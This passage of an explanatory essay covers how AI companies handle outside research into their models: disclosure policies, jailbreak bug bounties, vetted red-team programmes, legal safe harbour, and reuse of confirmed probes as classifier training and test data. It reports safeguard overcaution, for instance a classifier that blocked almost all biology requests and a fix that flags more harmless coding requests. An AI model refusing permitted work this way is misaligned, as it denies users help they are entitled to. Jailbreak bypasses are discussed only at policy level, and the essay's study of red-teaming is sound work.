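| Disclosure policy | A way to report flaws, sometimes with legal protection | The company sets the rules for testing and publication |
| Bug bounty | Payment for accepted reports | The company decides which flaws qualify |
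| Legal safe harbour | A promise not to sue over good-faith research | The promise doesn't by itself keep an account open |
| Vetted access | Fewer blocks, or commissioned testing work | The company usually chooses who takes part |

CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* describes Anthropic's disclosure policy, which asks researchers to do only what is needed to prove a vulnerability exists and requires them to notify the company before telling anyone else. Anthropic says it supports publication and wants only to coordinate the timing. The limit on testing suits refusals less well than it suits flaws like a broken login page. One successful attempt proves the login flaw, but a researcher may need hundreds of attempts to show that one wording works more often than another.

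Bug bounties give skilled outsiders a reason to report a gap in a safeguard instead of selling or using it. Researchers can report hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 to Anthropic through HackerOne, a company that runs these programmes. Providers learn little from such a programme about the innocent users whom a classifier blocks, since it rewards people for getting past the safeguard.

Vetted programmes can provide deeper access, but the company keeps more control over the research. OpenAI selects members of its red-team network from applicants and commissions their work, which may take as little as five to ten hours a year. This helps OpenAI find problems it already wants to investigate, but it serves researchers poorly if they suspect a problem the company would rather not study.

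Legal protection has improved since Longpre and colleagues made their case. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some model safety research after reading an early draft of their proposal. HackerOne (2026) has introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over authorised research and to support researchers if somebody else does. HackerOne's definition of good faith excludes research conducted for extortion, so the bounties would not have protected the extortionist.

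### Turning probes into tests and training data

The provider can use a message to repair the safeguard, whether it came from a researcher or an attacker. Repairing the safeguard may do more good than punishing the sender, because the repair also works against the next person who tries the same thing. Anthropic says it strengthened its safeguards using what it learned from the operations described in its September report.

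A careful provider would first have a person decide what the system should have done with the message. It would then send the message several times to distinguish a repeatable weakness from a chance failure. It could use some confirmed probes for training and keep others for tests. All variants of one probe should stay in the same set. Otherwise the model may pass a test because it was trained on nearly the same message.

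The human decision matters because most flagged accounts may belong to innocent users. If the provider trained a classifier to block everything those accounts sent, the classifier would learn to block ordinary users who resemble probers. Those users would reword their requests and attract more flags, and the next round of training could make the problem worse.

A safeguard trained on correctly labeled probes can still block too much. If every confirmed probe in the training set mentions a software vulnerability, the classifier may learn to block the whole subject, because nothing in the set shows that most questions about vulnerabilities are harmless. The provider therefore needs to include harmless requests that closely resemble the probes. Guo and colleagues' model became much less helpful when they left such requests out.

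Anthropic's response to the Amazon report had a similar drawback. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't say how many more, so outsiders can't tell whether the fix does more good than harm, especially since the company considers the original bypass minor.

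Retraining can also reduce mistaken blocks. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how Anthropic later rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, and produced new training data. In Anthropic's tests, the new classifier diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Anthropic also checked that the new classifier still generally reacted to dangerous material.

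If so, Anthropic is now willing to let Fable 5 answer most of the requests that the old classifier diverted. The improvement mainly helps students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Professional biologists still can't use the model for much of their work because Anthropic continues to divert requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design.
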